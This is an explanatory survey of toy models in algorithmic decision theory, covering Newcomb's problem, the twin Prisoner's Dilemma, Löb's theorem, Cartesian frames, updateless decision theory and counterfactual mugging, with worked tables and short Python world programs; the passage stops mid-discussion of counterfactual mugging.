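# Toy models of agents choosing among options in algorithmic decision theory

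## What a toy model of choice contains

Algorithmic decision theory is the study of choice by agents that are computations. Ordinary decision theory is about which of an agent's options is best. The algorithmic version must first explain what it means for a program to choose among several outputs, because a deterministic program with a fixed input has exactly one output, which anyone with the source code and enough time can work out. This matters in practice when another part of the world runs or reads the same code and acts on the result. Researchers study the problem with toy models, which are mathematical structures that specify an agent, its options, a world and a measure of success, and are small enough to prove theorems about. Many of these models come from people at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. "Algorithmic decision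 theory" is also the name of a branch of computer science that builds algorithms for decision support and has held its own conferences since 2009, according to ADT 2026's *9th International Conference on Algorithmic Decision Theory*.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) begins with an obvious method for deciding well, which is to calculate the expected utility of each available action and pick the action with the highest. A deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment will take only one action. Applying the method therefore requires a list of the actions the procedure "could have taken" and, for each action it does not take, a description of a world in which it does. The paper sets the list aside and works on the descriptions. Most toy models do the same, and the modeller writes down the options by hand.

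Adding randomness does not remove the difficulty. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), a good decision process should be deterministic, returning the same answer whenever it is given the same relevant facts. Even when the best answer is to mix between actions, the process can compute the probabilities and leave the random draw to something else. Suppose *b* is the only optimal action on input *x*. An optimal procedure *f* returns *b*, so for any other action *c*, "*f*(*x*) = *c*" is false in the same way that a wrong sum is false. But *f* had to evaluate *c* to find out that *b* was better. A claim about what would follow from *c*, when the agent will never do *c*, is called an action counterfactual. The models differ mainly in where these counterfactuals come from.

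### The decision table

The oldest of the models is a table. Each row is an option, something the agent can do. Each column is a state, a way the world might be that is not up to the agent to pick. A row and a column together fix an outcome, and a utility is a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* fills in such a table for a student who wonders whether to study for an exam:

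| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

Whichever column she looks at, not studying scores higher, by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails. An option that does better than another in every state dominates it, and the student happily concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to treat the columns as if they stood still, when studying changes her chance of passing. Expected utility allows for this. It weights each outcome by the probability of its state if the agent takes the option in question:

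EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

The student gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study after all.

The meaning of "if" in the formula matters. It may mean that the option is evidence for the state, or that the option would help bring the state about. The two readings agree for the exam, but they differ in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss doesn't influence the second.

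### Outside the world and inside it

The table also works only if the agent is given a function from options to outcomes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show how much this assumes. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He chooses by picking the best input, written arg max *f*(*a*), which is the action *a* at which the reward *f*(*a*) is largest. He can hold the entire game in his head, and since he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, is in the same position as Alexei. It weighs every computable environment that it might be in, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of those environments contains a copy of it.

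Emmy and her decision are part of the world she is trying to improve, so she has no function *f* separate from herself. Because she is smaller than the world, it can also contain copies of her and things that predict her. If she reasons about herself as she does about everything else, she may come to know what she will do. She then can't use conditional probability to evaluate an action she is certain not to take, because the probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(B and A) / P(A), which for that action is 0/0. An ideal Bayesian reasoner can hardly avoid this problem, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a known deterministic program will output.

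If the agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, the fraction is well defined but can still mislead. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it takes the better action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum for a reset. The better action therefore looks bad because of damage it doesn't cause.

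Emmy's problem usually looks easy from the outside. Demski and Garrabrant's explanation is that whoever states a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and can try different agents in the same slot. Making that division is most of the difficulty, and Emmy cannot do it from inside the world. Toy models include the division from the start. They define a decision problem as a world with a slot for an agent, often written as a world program, which calls the agent and returns the resulting utility. The modeller scores agents from outside, while the agent has to reach its output using only what the model supplies, and an agent may score well for reasons it could not itself have used.

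### Newcomb's problem

Two test problems recur throughout the field. In both, something in the world matches what the agent will do, but the agent's action does not cause the match. The physicist William Newcomb devised the older one, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. She is very reliable, she has left the room, and the agent knows all of this.

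| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Here the two readings of "if" come apart. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of a counterfactual, where "A > S" means that S would hold if the agent did A:

EDT: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

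CDT: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A and Sᵢ)

Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version in 1978. Other versions use no counterfactuals and instead build the causal facts into the states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all the versions recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

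Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a record of 99% accuracy. Let utility be money. The evidential agent conditions on each option in turn:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The causal agent reasons that the boxes are already full or empty and that nothing it does now can alter that. The probability that the opaque box is full is some number *p*, the same in both sums:

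- one box: *p* × 1,000,000
- two boxes: *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever *p* is, so the causal agent takes both. The predictor can follow this argument too, so she leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent typically gets $1,000.

The clash arises even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. If she is right with probability *q*, conditioning favours one box when *q* × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which happens when *q* is above 0.5005. Lewis (1979) derived this threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. The evidential calculation does, however, require an agent that is uncertain what it will do. An agent certain that it will take both boxes cannot condition on taking one, because the calculation gives 0/0, as it did for Emmy. One-boxing then drops out of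 the comparison and the agent takes both. For the same reason, an agent certain that it will take one box takes one. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential agent will do anything at all if its prior beliefs are extreme enough.

Philosophers have argued over the two answers for more than fifty years. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents an argument for taking both boxes in which a friend knows what is in the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would pay more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice before she gives it and can follow it even if she does not exist. One-boxers reply that nearly everybody who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everybody who takes both leaves with a thousand. The causal theorist answers that people in business class are richer than people in economy, but flying business class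 did not make them rich. On this view, one-boxers were lucky in the boxes they faced, and the problem rewards irrationality.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the charge that Newcomb's problem is unfair. They grant that a predictor who paid only agents that follow the rule "take whichever action comes first in the alphabet" would be unfair, because she would be paying for how an agent reaches its decision. Newcomb's predictor considers only which boxes the agent will take, and any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box. Toy modellers call a problem extensional, or fair, when its outcome depends only on the agent's output and not on the code that produces it.

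Causal theorists can concede that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even though the act of one-boxing is irrational. This is a subtle position when the agent is a human, but it concedes a lot when the agent is a program, because whoever writes the program chooses its disposition.

Conditioning also has an awkward consequence, which Schwarz sets as an exercise. An evidential agent can be willing to pay a large sum to avoid learning something. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays her $100,000. Once the agent has seen the contents, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent can expect about $11,000. If it pays, it stays ignorant, takes one box and expects $990,000 less the fee.

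Many researchers are dissatisfied with both formulas. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT, that other published examples support EDT, and that a new account has to cover both. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) says that both kinds of agent get the causal structure of the situation wrong, though it still uses Newcomb's problem as a test case.

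### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The other test problem replaces the predictor with a second agent. Two players sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each either cooperates or defects, and each knows that the other thinks exactly as they do. In the toy models the twin is usually a second copy of the same program. The payoffs to one player are these:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
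| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting dominates cooperating. If *p* is the probability that the twin cooperates, the causal formula gives 3*p* for cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1 for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + *p*. An evidential agent that is 99% sure its twin will make the same choice cooperates, because it calculates 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97 for cooperating and 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 for defecting.

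Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's problem is puzzling because the million depends on a prediction that the agent's choice does not affect. The prediction need not come before the choice, or be made at all, as long as some process occurs whose result could have justified one. The simplest such process is simulation, in which a replica of the agent is placed in a replica of the predicament and observed. The replica could be made of flesh and blood, bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. A fellow prisoner is a less exact replica but easier to find. Lewis favoured defecting, and taking both boxes, however accurate the replica.

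His identity is exact for the payoffs he chose, in which defecting adds $1,000 whatever the other prisoner does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting adds 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Conditioning then favours cooperation only when the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%, compared with 50.05% in Newcomb's problem.

Two copies of one deterministic program match with probability 1, so the outcomes in the cells worth 5 and 0 cannot occur, but the causal formula still uses them. Soares and Fallenstein trace the disagreement to two questions a programmer might ask. A programmer who can rewrite one copy after the copying is done should make it defect, which is what CDT correctly yields. One who is writing the code that both copies will run should make it cooperate, but CDT wrongly yields defection here too, because it holds one copy's action fixed while varying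 the other's.

### Proofs about programs

Some of the models give the agent a theorem prover instead of probabilities or a causal graph. The agent searches for proofs about what would follow from its actions, and a few ideas from mathematical logic determine how well this can work.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in the system is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. The usual choice here is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in which 2 + 2 = 4 has a proof of a few lines. Arithmetic can also describe what programs do, because programs are strings of symbols and numbers can encode strings. "Program A outputs 1" can therefore be written as a sentence about numbers. If A halts with output 1, that sentence has a proof in Peano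 arithmetic that follows the run step by step.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. A sound system must be consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may contain a false axiom that it cannot refute.

An agent that reasons about itself also needs a way to mention itself. Pasting a program's source code into the program does not work, because the result is a longer program whose source code is no longer the text inside it. Quining gets round this, and the trick works in English too:

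> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with a full copy of it. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how a program can likewise obtain a full copy of its own text, and the same theorem lets two programs each refer to the other's full text.

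Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. For example, a program could check every proof in Peano arithmetic in turn and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program runs forever, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it does. If we add to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that the program halts, the resulting system is consistent but unsound.

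Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, generalises this. If □X means "Peano arithmetic has a proof of X", the theorem is that whenever Peano arithmetic proves □X → X ("if X is provable, then X"), it also proves X. In symbols, □(□X → X) → □X. Peano arithmetic therefore proves □X → X only for those X that it proves anyway. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* takes X to be "2 + 2 = 5". Peano arithmetic refutes X, so within the system □X → X is equivalent to "X is not provable", which is a way of asserting consistency. If Peano arithmetic proved that assertion, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5, so Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's.

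Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □X → X but does not prove X. Then one can add "not X" as an axiom without contradiction. The enlarged system proves both □X → X and "not X", so it proves that X is not provable in Peano arithmetic. This is equivalent to the enlarged system being consistent, so the system proves its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem.

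For agents, the interesting cases are those in which X is about the program that searches for the proof. Let a program *P* search the proofs of Peano arithmetic for one that shows "*P* outputs 1", output 1 if it finds such a proof, and otherwise run for ever. Löb's theorem implies that *P* outputs 1, although it may seem equally possible that no proof exists and *P* searches for ever. If "*P* outputs 1" has a proof, the search will reach it and *P* will output 1. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □X → X for X = "*P* outputs 1". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves X, and the search succeeds.

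Patrick LaVictoire, whose introduction to Löb's theorem appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), says so many of the institute's papers cite the theorem because this sort of loop arises whenever an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. The loop can also lead an agent to make the worse choice. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof-searching agent offered either five dollars or ten can prove that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, so it takes the five.

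## Options as rows of a table: Savage, Jeffrey and Cartesian frames

The student deciding whether to study had two options because someone wrote two rows in her table. Decision theorists have mostly asked how to rank the rows, and less often what can count as a row. Leonard Savage, Richard Jeffrey and Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, each built a formal theory on a different answer to the second question.

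### Functions and propositions

Savage, a statistician, set out the standard axioms for expected utility in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He defined an act as a function from states to outcomes, and any function will do. Suppose the states are rain and sun, and the outcomes are staying dry with free hands, staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and getting wet. Each state can have any of the three outcomes, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 acts:

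| | Sun: dry, hands free | Sun: dry, carrying | Sun: wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain: dry, hands free | – | – | – |
| Rain: dry, carrying | carry it only in rain | always carry it | – |
| Rain: wet | never carry it | carry it only in sun | – |

Someone who owns an umbrella and can see the weather could perform four of these acts. The five marked with a dash are also acts in Savage's sense, but she could not perform them with an umbrella.

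Savage included acts the agent cannot perform because his theorem derives her beliefs from her preferences. If she thinks rain is more likely than sun, she should prefer "hands free in rain, wet in sun" to "wet in rain, hands free in sun". The second act is leaving the umbrella at home. The first is one of the acts marked with a dash, which she could never perform, but the theory still requires her to have preferences about it. In the full theory, which requires infinitely many states, preferences that obey the axioms fix one probability for each event and a utility for each outcome, up to the choice of a zero and a unit. The agent therefore has preferences over all of Savage's acts but can perform only some of them.

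Savage also worried that a table leaves too much out. He distinguished a small world, whose states, acts and outcomes the agent knows, from the larger, more detailed world it simplifies. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) ask what guarantees that the best act in the small world is also the best in a larger one.

Jeffrey, a philosopher, developed a theory that doesn't need the impossible acts. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), states, acts and outcomes are all propositions, and an act is a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". A single probability function covers all of them, so an agent might assign probability 0.6 to rain and 0.7 to carrying its umbrella. The evidential formula for expected utility gives the value of each act.

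A drawback of Jeffrey's approach is that the agent must have probabilities for its own acts. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that an agent still deciding has no such probabilities, or at least has no use for them in deciding. Jeffrey's formula also leaves the value of an act undefined if the act has probability zero, which was the problem in Emmy's case.

Jeffrey's definition does not specify what is in an agent's power. If somebody has borrowed the umbrella without telling its owner, carrying it is not in the owner's power, though she will deliberate as if it were. Brian Hedden argued in 2012 that an agent's options are only the decisions it can make at the time. On this view, the owner has the option of deciding to take the umbrella whether or not it is there. The question does not usually arise in toy models because their options are stipulated.

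### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's theory takes the list of options as given and derives consequences from it. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A, a set E and a function that takes an element *a* of A and an element *e* of E to a world *a*·*e* in W. A represents the agent, and its elements are the options. E represents the environment. A frame can be written as a table with a row for each option, a column for each element of E and a world in each cell. Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces.

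Each row of a frame is a function from columns to worlds, and so is an act in Savage's sense, but the frame contains only the rows the modeler includes. Identical rows count as one option, and identical columns count as one column. Garrabrant and colleagues say that treating options as rows fits Jeffrey's definition well, since the agent is free to choose any row. Unlike Jeffrey's agent, the agent in a frame assigns no probabilities to its own choices.

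The frame describes an agent's powers in terms of properties of the world. A property is a set S of worlds, such as the worlds in which it rains.

- S is ensurable if at least one row lies entirely inside S.
- S is preventable if at least one row lies entirely outside S.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is observable if, for any two rows *a*₀ and *a*₁, some row *a* agrees with *a*₀ in every column where *a*·*e* is in S, and with *a*₁ in every column where *a*·*e* is not in S.

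The fourth definition is based on what an agent can do rather than what it sees. An agent observes S if it can make its behaviour depend on S in any way it likes. This means that for any two of its options *a*₀ and *a*₁, it also has the option "if S, do as *a*₀ does, otherwise do as *a*₁ does".

### The umbrella, worked through

The main example in Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) is an agent that sees the weather and then chooses whether to carry an umbrella. The four worlds are umbrella and rain (*ur*), umbrella and sun (*us*), no umbrella and rain (*nr*), and no umbrella and sun (*ns*).

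| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carries it | *ur* | *us* |
| Never carries it | *nr* | *ns* |
| Carries it if and only if it rains | *ur* | *ns* |
| Carries it if and only if it is sunny | *nr* | *us* |

Four worlds make sixteen possible properties. Six are enough to show how all of them behave, because the rest are either negations of these or the same with the labels changed:

| Property | Ensurable | Preventable | Observable |
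|---|---|---|---|
| It has an umbrella {*ur*, *us*} | yes | yes | no |
| It has an umbrella exactly when it rains {*ur*, *ns*} | yes | yes | no |
| It rains {*ur*, *nr*} | no | no | yes |
| It gets wet {*nr*} | no | yes | no |
| It stays dry {*ur*, *us*, *ns*} | yes | no | no |
| Anything at all {*ur*, *us*, *nr*, *ns*} | yes | no | yes |

The first row of the frame lies inside "it has an umbrella" and the second lies outside, so the agent controls that property. The agent also controls "an umbrella exactly when it rains", because the third row lies inside it and the fourth lies outside. No row lies inside or outside "it rains", because every row has one cell in each column. Rain is observable because joining the rain cell of any row to the sun cell of any other always gives one of the four rows. For example, joining the rain cell of "never" to the sun cell of "always" gives the last row.

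An agent that must choose before seeing the weather has only the first two rows. It can still ensure that it stays dry by always carrying the umbrella. It no longer controls whether the umbrella matches the weather, and it cannot observe rain, because it has no option to carry the umbrella in rain and leave it at home in sun. Garrabrant (2020), in slides also titled *Cartesian Frames*, lists the properties for both versions. The second agent observes only the two trivial ones, one that holds in every world and one that holds in none.

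The frame does not distinguish basic options from policies built from them. Carrying and not carrying are the natural choice of basic options, with the other two rows as policies built from them, but one could equally take "match the rain" and "match the sun" as basic. Then "always carry it" becomes the conditional policy of matching the rain if it rains and matching the sun if it is sunny.

### Nothing is both observable and controllable

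No property in the table has "yes" in all three columns. Garrabrant proves that this holds for every frame with at least one column. Suppose S is controllable. Then there is a row *a*₁ whose worlds are all in S and a row *a*₀ whose worlds are all outside it. If S were also observable, the agent would have a row *a* for the instruction "if S, do as *a*₀ does, otherwise do as *a*₁ does". Pick any column. If *a* gives a world in S there, it must agree with *a*₀, whose world is outside S. If *a* gives a world outside S, it must agree with *a*₁, whose world is in S. Both cases are contradictory, much like a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. The argument needs at least one column, because an agent with options but no environment vacuously controls and observes every property.

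The proof uses only one column, so it yields a stronger test. If S is observable, every column must lie entirely inside S or entirely outside it, which means the environment alone settles whether S holds. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that S is observable. An agent that chooses before seeing the weather has a column for rain and a column for sun, but it can't observe the weather. A property can be both observable and ensurable only if it holds in every cell, as "anything at all" does, and the frame has at least one row.

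More options never reduce what an agent controls, but they can reduce what it observes. If the umbrella agent gains a machine that brings sunshine in every column, the rain column now contains a sunny world, so rain is no longer observable. In the extreme case, an agent with a row for each of the four worlds and a single column controls everything that can vary and observes only the trivial properties. A bystander with one row and four columns controls nothing and observes everything, because its only option automatically follows every conditional instruction.

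"Observable" thus differs from its everyday meaning. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds to the umbrella frame a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, with the same world in every row. The agent counts as observing whether the meteor strikes, even though it never exists in that column. It also loses control of everything, because every row now contains the meteor world, so no row can prevent a property that includes that world or ensure one that excludes it. The remedy is to assume that no meteor strikes, which means deleting the column.

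### Subagents and groups

Many frames can describe the same world, and much of the theory is about how they relate. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two ways for one agent to be a subagent of another. The first is commitment, which deletes rows from the table. For example, a driver who can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road becomes a subagent of her original self when she rules out the country road. The possible weather stays the same.

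The second moves part of the agent into the environment. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the only worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". As a team they face a single column, with a row for each pair of choices, and they control whether anyone presses the button. Alice on her own has two rows, and Bob's choice now supplies two columns:

| | Bob presses | Bob does not press |
|---|---|---|
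| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice does not press | pressed | not pressed |

Alice can ensure that someone presses the button but cannot prevent it. The team can prevent it, which neither member can do alone. In general, if each of the team's options is a pair (*x*, *y*), the frame for the member who chooses *x* has the other member's *y* as part of its columns. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation in the theory breaks down into two steps: a commitment by the larger agent, then a division of what remains.

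Reconstructing the team's frame from its members' frames is harder. Alice's frame does not show whether Bob alone controls the other button or shares control with a third person, so the members' frames do not determine the team's frame. Worlds that recorded who pressed each button would remove the ambiguity.

Division also gives frames a substitute for time. In a frame for a whole game of chess, each of Alice's rows is a complete strategy for White. She cannot observe Black's first move, because her own first move cannot depend on it. Treating her first move as part of the environment leaves a later Alice who can observe Black's first move but can no longer control her own.

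### Newcomb's problem as a frame

Garrabrant and colleagues describe Newcomb's problem as an ordinary decision matrix, with two rows for the choices, two columns for whether the opaque box holds the million, and a world in each of the four cells. If the predictor is perfect, the agent cannot take only the opaque box and find it empty, or take both boxes and find the million. The cells for these impossible worlds cannot be left blank, because a frame must have a world in every cell, and deleting either column would remove a possible world along with an impossible one.

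The same four worlds fit into a different frame:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | full, $1,000,000 | empty, $0 |
| Takes two boxes | empty, $1,000 | full, $1,001,000 |

Here the impossible worlds fill one column. Deleting it leaves a single column, in which taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. Any frame restricted to the two possible worlds reduces to this single column. The agent takes one box in only one of those worlds and both boxes in only the other, so each row must lead to the same world in every column, which makes all the columns duplicates. For the twin Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies, the same reasoning leaves one column, with mutual cooperation in one row and mutual defection in the other.

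In the one-column frame the agent controls whether the opaque box holds the million, whereas in the original matrix it controls only how many boxes it takes. A causal theorist will say that the one-column frame assumes a power over the past that the agent does not have, and a one-boxer will say that the matrix includes worlds that cannot happen. The theory of frames does not settle this disagreement, because whoever writes down a frame's options must first decide what the agent can vary and what stays fixed.

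Making the opaque box transparent would not make its contents observable in Garrabrant's sense. If the agent's policy settles what a perfect predictor puts in the box, then the box is full in some rows of a single column and empty in others. Its contents therefore fail the column test for observability, even though the agent can see inside the box.

If the predictor is imperfect, all four worlds are possible and both columns stay. The frame contains no probabilities, so it is the same whether she is right 99% of the time or half the time. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities to later work and expect utilities to be easier to add. But adding probabilities to the columns brings back the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, because the same averaging rule gives different answers for different choices of columns. If the columns are "full" and "empty", with fixed probabilities,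 the result matches the causal calculation and favours taking both boxes. If they are "right" and "wrong", with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, it matches the evidential calculation and favours taking one.

Cartesian frames also leave out computation. Every row is available to the agent by stipulation, including rows that a deterministic program would never output, and the frame contains no procedure for choosing one. The frame has the same single column whether the perfect predictor ran the agent's code, read it or guessed correctly by luck.

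## A world program that takes the policy as input

A Cartesian frame can record that a prediction matches an action, but not why. A world program can, because it contains the steps that produce the match. In this model its slot takes a policy, which is a complete rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. To choose, one tries each policy in the slot and keeps the one with the highest utility:

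best policy = arg max Env(policy)

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor takes a few lines of Python:

```python
def newcomb(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    opaque_box = 1_000_000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    action = policy()
    if action == "one box":
        return opaque_box
    return opaque_box + 1_000
```

The program calls the policy twice, first to make the prediction and then to choose which boxes to take. The prediction and the action are linked only because both calls run the same code on the same input and so return the same answer. The agent has nothing to observe, so there are only two policies. The program returns 1,000,000 for "one box" and 1,000 for "two boxes".

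The twin Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure:

```python
def twin_dilemma(policy):
    mine = policy()
    twins = policy()
    payoff = {("C", "C"): 3, ("C", "D"): 0,
              ("D", "C"): 5, ("D", "D"): 1}
    return payoff[mine, twins]
```

Cooperating returns 3 and defecting returns 1, and no policy reaches the other two payoffs.

To model a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one can add a random draw that reverses her prediction in 1% of runs. The average payoffs then match the evidential agent's figures of 990,000 and 11,000. In other problems, the highest-scoring policy can differ from the evidential agent's choice. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is pleasant and harmless. An evidential agent may abstain because smoking would be evidence that it has the gene. In the world program, the lines that produce the gene and the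 cancer don't call the policy, so the policy of smoking scores higher.

### From single outputs to whole policies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed the theory behind this model in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code S and a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must choose an output Y. The instruction "run S" is not enough to make this choice, because the question is what S should be. Dai starts with what would follow if S returned Y on input X. Any program that calls S on X would receive Y, and one can trace the effects through the rest of that program's run. He treats the physical universe as one such program.

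Dai's algorithm has a list of programs and a utility function over the ways they might run. When it receives input X, it estimates how the programs would run for each possible output and returns the output with the highest expected utility. The estimates come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai leaves unspecified because how to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts was an open problem.

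The theory later became known as updateless decision theory, because Dai's algorithm never updates its probabilities on X. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives probability zero to the worlds its observations rule out and rescales the rest. In Dai's algorithm, a program that does not depend on what S returns on X keeps its weight, but it runs the same way whichever output the algorithm picks, so it does not affect the comparison between outputs.

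Observations still matter, because the policy can give a different output for each one. In one of Dai's examples, the algorithm watches someone draw balls from an urn of five red and five white, and before each draw it states the probability of red. It earns a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy always states the share of red among the remaining balls, as a Bayesian would, so it starts at 5/10 and moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red.

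Dai revised the theory in February 2010. The original version chose an output only for the input it had received. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published, describes how this can fail. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ.

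| Policy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| $10 on either side | $10 |
| $20 on either side | $20 |
| A different answer on each side | $0 |

If the agent expects that it would have said $10 on the other side, then saying $10 now earns $10 and saying $20 earns nothing. So it says $10, and its expectation about itself turns out to be correct. The revised version compares whole policies and always says $20. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

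EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where *f* is a policy, E is one way the listed programs might run, and M(f, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to E if the agent implements *f*. The sum is over every E. The agent finds the best policy *f*\* and then returns *f*\*(X). Only this last step uses the observation, so the agent could do the rest of the calculation once and remember the result.

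The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge restated the idea in June 2026 as a search over programs. He wanted to make functional decision theory look obvious. That theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, says that an agent should choose the output of its decision function. Millidge's version has no mathematical intuition, because it assumes that the environment is a known program that can be run with each policy. He grants that the search is usually intractable. Two actions and thirty possible observations already give more than a billion policies.

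### Counterfactual mugging

Choosing a policy differs from choosing an action when the world program calls the policy on an observation other than the one the agent has made. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is the standard example. Omega, a perfectly honest and accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails.

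```python
def mugging(policy, coin):
    pays = policy("tails") == "pay"
    if coin == "tails":
        return -100 if pays else 0
    return 10_000 if pays else 0
```

The program evaluates `policy("tails")` even when the coin lands heads. Before the coin flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth 0. An agent that sees tails and then compares actions finds that paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing.

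Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes mistakenly rewards agents that would refuse. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *q*, paying is better when *q* is above 0.505.

Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay once they have seen tails, though they would often commit to paying if asked earlier. According to LessWrong, the causal agent will commit before Omega scans it, because the prediction is then an effect of the commitment, but it will refuse after the scan, even if nobody has seen the coin yet. An evidential agent that takes its choice as evidence of the prediction will commit at any time until it sees the coin. Either agent may also pay on tails if it suspects it is the copy inside Omega's simulation.

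Threats raise the same issue. Suppose Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Carrying out the threat now would only leave her worse off, so a causal agent wouldn't do it. A policy of carrying out such threats can still be worthwhile if people like Bob seldom steal from those who follow it.

### Whether an agent that has seen the coin should pay

After the coin lands tails, the agent seems to have no reason to pay, because it can no longer receive the $10,000. Nesov also rules out the usual reasons for paying anyway. The agent did not hear about the game before the toss, so it could not commit to paying in advance, and it will never meet Omega again. The coin would also land the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, so the agent cannot justify paying on the grounds that many of its copies are collecting the money elsewhere.

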